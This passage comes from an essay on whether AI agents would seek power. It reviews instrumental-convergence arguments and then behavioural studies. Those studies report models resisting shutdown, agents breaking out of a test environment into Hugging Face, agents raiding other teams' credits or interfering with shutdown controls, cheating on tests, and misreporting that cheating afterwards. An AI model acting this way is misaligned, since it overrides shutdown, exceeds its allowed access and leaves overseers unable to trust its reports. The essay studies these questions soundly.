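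The argument also conflicts with Gallow's. In his case about the two prizes, Sia ranks every world by the desires she has when she chooses, including worlds where she later has different ones. He describes this as standard expected utility theory. If she would rather keep her desires and get b, the theory counts changing them as irrational, because that leads to a history she now ranks lower. Southan, Ward and Semler have to deny that instrumental rationality requires her to rank futures this way. If they are right, the 2/3 figure describes only agents that happen to rank them this way. A critic of Bostrom therefore can't simply add the timing problem to Gallow's results.

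### Replies to the timing problem

In another example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She knows this and does not press it. A critic on LessWrong argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that her choice will prevent it.

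Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent is normally irrational if it ensures that it will later lack the means to its end. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent can't fail to achieve the goal until it no longer has it. The critic answers that being irrational about means is not taking the necessary ones, whether or not the agent still has the goal when it fails to achieve it.

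The critic seems to have the stronger argument. Suppose Marian instead poured away the only paint on the first day while expecting to keep her goal. Southan, Ward and Semler would agree that this was irrational. But judged from the first day, pouring away the paint and letting the goal lapse have the same result, a wall that isn't blue. They differ in what Marian will want on the second day, but her goal on the first day is about the wall, not about what she will want later.

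Some commenters thought the argument applies only to short-sighted agents. Suppose two acts would each make ten paperclips now, but one would also change the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the next batch would have no preference, but one that cares about its lifetime total of paperclips would prefer the act that leaves its goal unchanged. A commenter also cited work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who found that an agent will resist changes to its goal if it judges the future by its current goal. Southan replied that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because an agent could look ahead using its current goal and still regard a failure to achieve it as unimportant if it would no longer have that goal when the failure occurred.

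Seth Herd, another commenter, doubted that such an agent has a goal in the ordinary sense. He argued that if it doesn't care whether it achieves something, it lacks the desire that would make it pursue that thing. Southan replied that this was the issue he most needed to elaborate on, and that he was already writing a paper about it.

AI systems might also keep their goals for reasons unrelated to what rationality requires. One commenter expected developers to build agents that judge the future by their present values, because people roughly do this, current models seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that don't. The commenter added that an agent that judged each future moment by whatever values it would have then would want to give itself very easy goals. Southan found the prediction plausible and objected only that it relies on more assumptions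 than Bostrom would like, since the convergence thesis was meant to cover even a superintelligence radically different from anything people know. Those extra assumptions matter less to someone worried about systems that resemble today's.

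## Whether AI agents would seek power: the defenders' case and Thorstad's reply

Joseph Carlsmith, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo with Adam Bales have recently argued that AI agents could be dangerous. They openly rely on assumptions about how developers train AI systems, not on the range of goals a mind could have. They also tend to speak of power rather than resources.

In Thorstad's account, Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that agents with the goals people want will be much harder to build than agents with bad goals that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the agents with bad goals will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control, which will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports this argument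 by explaining both why agents with bad goals would seek power and why agents with good goals are hard to build, since it is hard to think of useful goals that power would not serve.

### Goals that come from training

An AI is misaligned, roughly, if it has goals that people did not intend or would not want. One cause is a badly chosen reward. Developers can't write down exactly what they value, so they reward something easier to measure. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours to test its drugs.

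Goals can also generalise badly to new situations. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Developers may not notice such goals in a large system, because its inner workings are hard to interpret and a system seeking power over people would gain nothing by revealing this to them.

This argument avoids part of Sharadin's objection, because he allows that particular goals can be dangerous and the defenders no longer leave open what the agent wants. It also helps their case that the goals in their examples are unlike wanting a stick of gum. Collecting keys has no point of completion, and a cure for cancer can nearly always come sooner if more laboratories work on it. If training tends to produce open-ended goals, the defenders have the premise that Sharadin says Bostrom never supplied, but a few simple game-playing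 agents are weak evidence that it does.

Defenders still need to say what the alternative to seeking power is. Carlsmith, in a passage Tarsney quotes, writes that a misaligned agent will generally have "incentives, other things equal, to gain and maintain forms of power". Other things are not equal if an attempt to gain power might fail, or if a modest amount of power would serve the agent's goals just as well.

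### Shuffling the rewards

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents would seek power. Most later theorems build on *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent in their model moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and a reward counts for less the later it comes. They define power as the agent's expected ability to reach rewarding states in the future.

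Turner and colleagues keep the layout of the states fixed, shuffle the rewards among them and ask which move is best each time. If two moves lead to separate regions, and one region offers a copy of every future the other offers plus some more, then the move to the region with more futures is favoured by at least as many shuffles as the other move. Shutdown does badly in this count because it leads only to itself.

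An invented example shows why. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any of three rooms. The four states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent does best to stay on in the other 18. With nine rooms, shutdown would be best in a tenth of cases.

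Turner and colleagues infer that agents that maximise their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Shuffling rewards does not account for training, which makes some goals more likely than others. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) try to include it. They assume that training makes an agent perform well in the states it visits, and that every set of rewards compatible with this performance is equally likely. If the agent then reaches an unfamiliar state where shutdown is one of many options, most of those sets favour an option other than shutdown.

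In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because today's systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is. A model that would not steal a garden snake is therefore unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. This seems right about ordinary theft, but it is less reassuring about requests to shut down during a catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that developers might improve safety by training systems on many such requests.

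### Tarsney's grain of truth

Tarsney looks for a result that does not depend on rewards or on a particular environment. He responds to Gallow and Thorstad by name, but not to Sharadin.

Tarsney's agent faces a series of choices that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives a "lottery", a set of probabilities for those outcomes. He models ignorance about the agent's goals with a randomly generated utility function. No outcome is likelier than another to have a high value, no assignment of values is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the values are independent. A ranking of situations is strictly convergent if, for any two of them, such an agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1.

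On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Suppose one situation offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more. Preferring the first situation is strictly convergent, because the extra lottery might be the agent's favourite and the agent loses nothing by having it. Now suppose the first situation extends the range in every direction, so that the agent could take any lottery from the smaller range and shift a little probability from any possible outcome to any other. The agent can then always improve on the best lottery in the smaller range by shifting some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Preferring this kind of power is absolutely convergent, and the agent will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

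These results support some of the goals on Bostrom's list, including survival and gaining information. A dead agent has only one lottery available, which a living agent could roughly match by doing nothing. An agent that acquires free information can always ignore it. Tarsney finds the link to resources more tenuous, because the claim that money or computing power helps with every possible end requires a good deal of idealisation.

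Gallow objected that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but informative, partly because they show that an agent may take risks for power.

The results also clarify Sharadin's gum example. If a dollar makes the gum certain, a million dollars can't make it more certain, so the extra money does not raise the chance of every outcome the buyer could want. If a dollar leaves some doubt, the extra money might. Tarsney's strongest result therefore applies only when the agent's present position guarantees nothing it could want.

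Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and then the rankings often do not apply. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations could be convergent in his sense. His proof compares two abilities in a case with four possible outcomes. One lets the agent eliminate an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, expects a value of 1 from eliminating the bad outcome but only 5/6 from boosting a good one. An agent that values a single outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects only 1/3 from elimination but 1/2 from boosting. Which ability gives more power, in a sense that predicts choices, therefore depends on which kind of agent is more likely.

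Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because it is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power is nearly as good. Convergence therefore predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining such power, unless its prospects are already excellent or the downsides of trying are very large. Tarsney thinks it may predict rather little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such control.

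He also points out that one agent can have power without taking it from another. If several friends want the same pizza, and each would give way to anyone who asked for something else, each friend has absolute power over the order. Conflict begins when agents want different things and will not defer. He leaves open how often that would lead an AI to disempower people, and does not claim that real systems will have anything like random goals.

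### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* distinguishes wanting some power from taking all of it. An agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful, as his bank-robbery example showed. And even if agents do pursue some power, that doesn't establish what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a way of pursuing power, but almost nobody tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing.

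Misalignment also comes in degrees, and a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. Thorstad thinks the defenders need a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one whose other goals could become valuable enough to outweigh it. An open-ended goal could become that valuable if each additional key or digit counted as much as the one before. The defenders' best reply is probably to show that training produces goals of this kind in capable systems, which the examples so far do not show.

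Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem, one of which he calls premise shifting. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not stop an agent that was already taking over, but not why the agent would want to take over. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources would fill this gap if they had an argument for it. Their notion of power does not fill it, because it means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks that. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power comes closer, though it too assumes ignorance about what the agent wants.

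Another objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be best. If defenders accept this, people could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with that answer but points out that it gives up the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. The objection weakens the proof more than its conclusion, because an agent whose goal lies in the outside world would have reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, however many states each contained.

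Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of the many crimes he could commit against her, but that does not make him likely to commit any. The shuffled values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them, and the theorem does not model how agents acquire values.

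### What models say and what they do

Thorstad expects training to go better than the defenders fear because developers of a language model do not have to reduce a goal to a crude formula. The model has already learned a great deal about morality and human instructions from text. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

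The exchange shows that the model can recognise Russell's mistake, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act while pursuing its own goal. Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon also applies here, since an agent can know what it ought to do without wanting to do it.

Evidence from behavioural tests is mixed. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task. All five models cheated at least once, though AISI had not prompted any of them to. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI regards such figures as lower bounds, but cautions that cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive.

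The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. Models' own accounts of their behaviour are therefore unreliable.

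Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

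Cheating on a task is not power-seeking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The agent was careless of other people's interests, but it did not try to control anyone. Still, these tests measure how prone models are to exploit badly specified goals, and Thorstad had argued that moral understanding makes them much less prone to do so. The best results support him, but the worst suggest that understanding is not enough and that much depends on how a developer trains the model.

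Two other findings InternetUA mentions favour the defenders more. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in training then behaved worse in other ways. The break-in is a real case of agents gaining unauthorised access in pursuit of a trivial goal, though it is far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

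### Shutdown requests

Thorstad discusses resistance to shutdown separately in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better by continuing to run will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad answers with a story about his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to shut down changes the situation, because it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful and because an agent may care about doing as people ask. Both reasons apply only to an agent that already cares about human interests or wishes. Thorstad says defenders who doubt that AI would care need to argue for that doubt.

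Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 carried on past the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction to comply took priority over all other instructions.

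Thorstad accepts that this is some evidence of shutdown resistance but thinks it is weak evidence about catastrophes. Nothing harmful depended on the task, it was a single study of a single task, and most of the resistance that continued despite the instruction came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when they explained exactly how to comply, and when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them after the shutdown. A model that cared about its own survival should have resisted more on learning this, so confusion about the instructions seems a better explanation in these cases.

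But clear wording does not always help. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues found most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it came in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it came in the user's message. This makes the models' behaviour hard to predict, though it does not look like a steady desire to survive.

Developers have since replaced all three models, and nobody seems to have published the same test on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A more recent study, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), tested a wider range of behaviour. It gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or interfering with shutdown controls. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680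 runs (5.1 per cent), including some where the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

Raising the stakes made no difference. The agents took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open, and in 37 of 210 when the shortcut was the only way to finish the task. They also took a permitted shortcut much less often when it was useless. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that a shortcut's usefulness is part of why agents take it, but they found no sign of coherent planning against the user and do not think the results confirm the convergence thesis.

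The pattern fits Sharadin's view that what an agent has reason to do depends on its alternatives. It also gives Thorstad some support, since the agents did not take the shortcut in more than four-fifths of the blocked runs, even though it would have helped. In one of those runs, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of credits and left the task unfinished.
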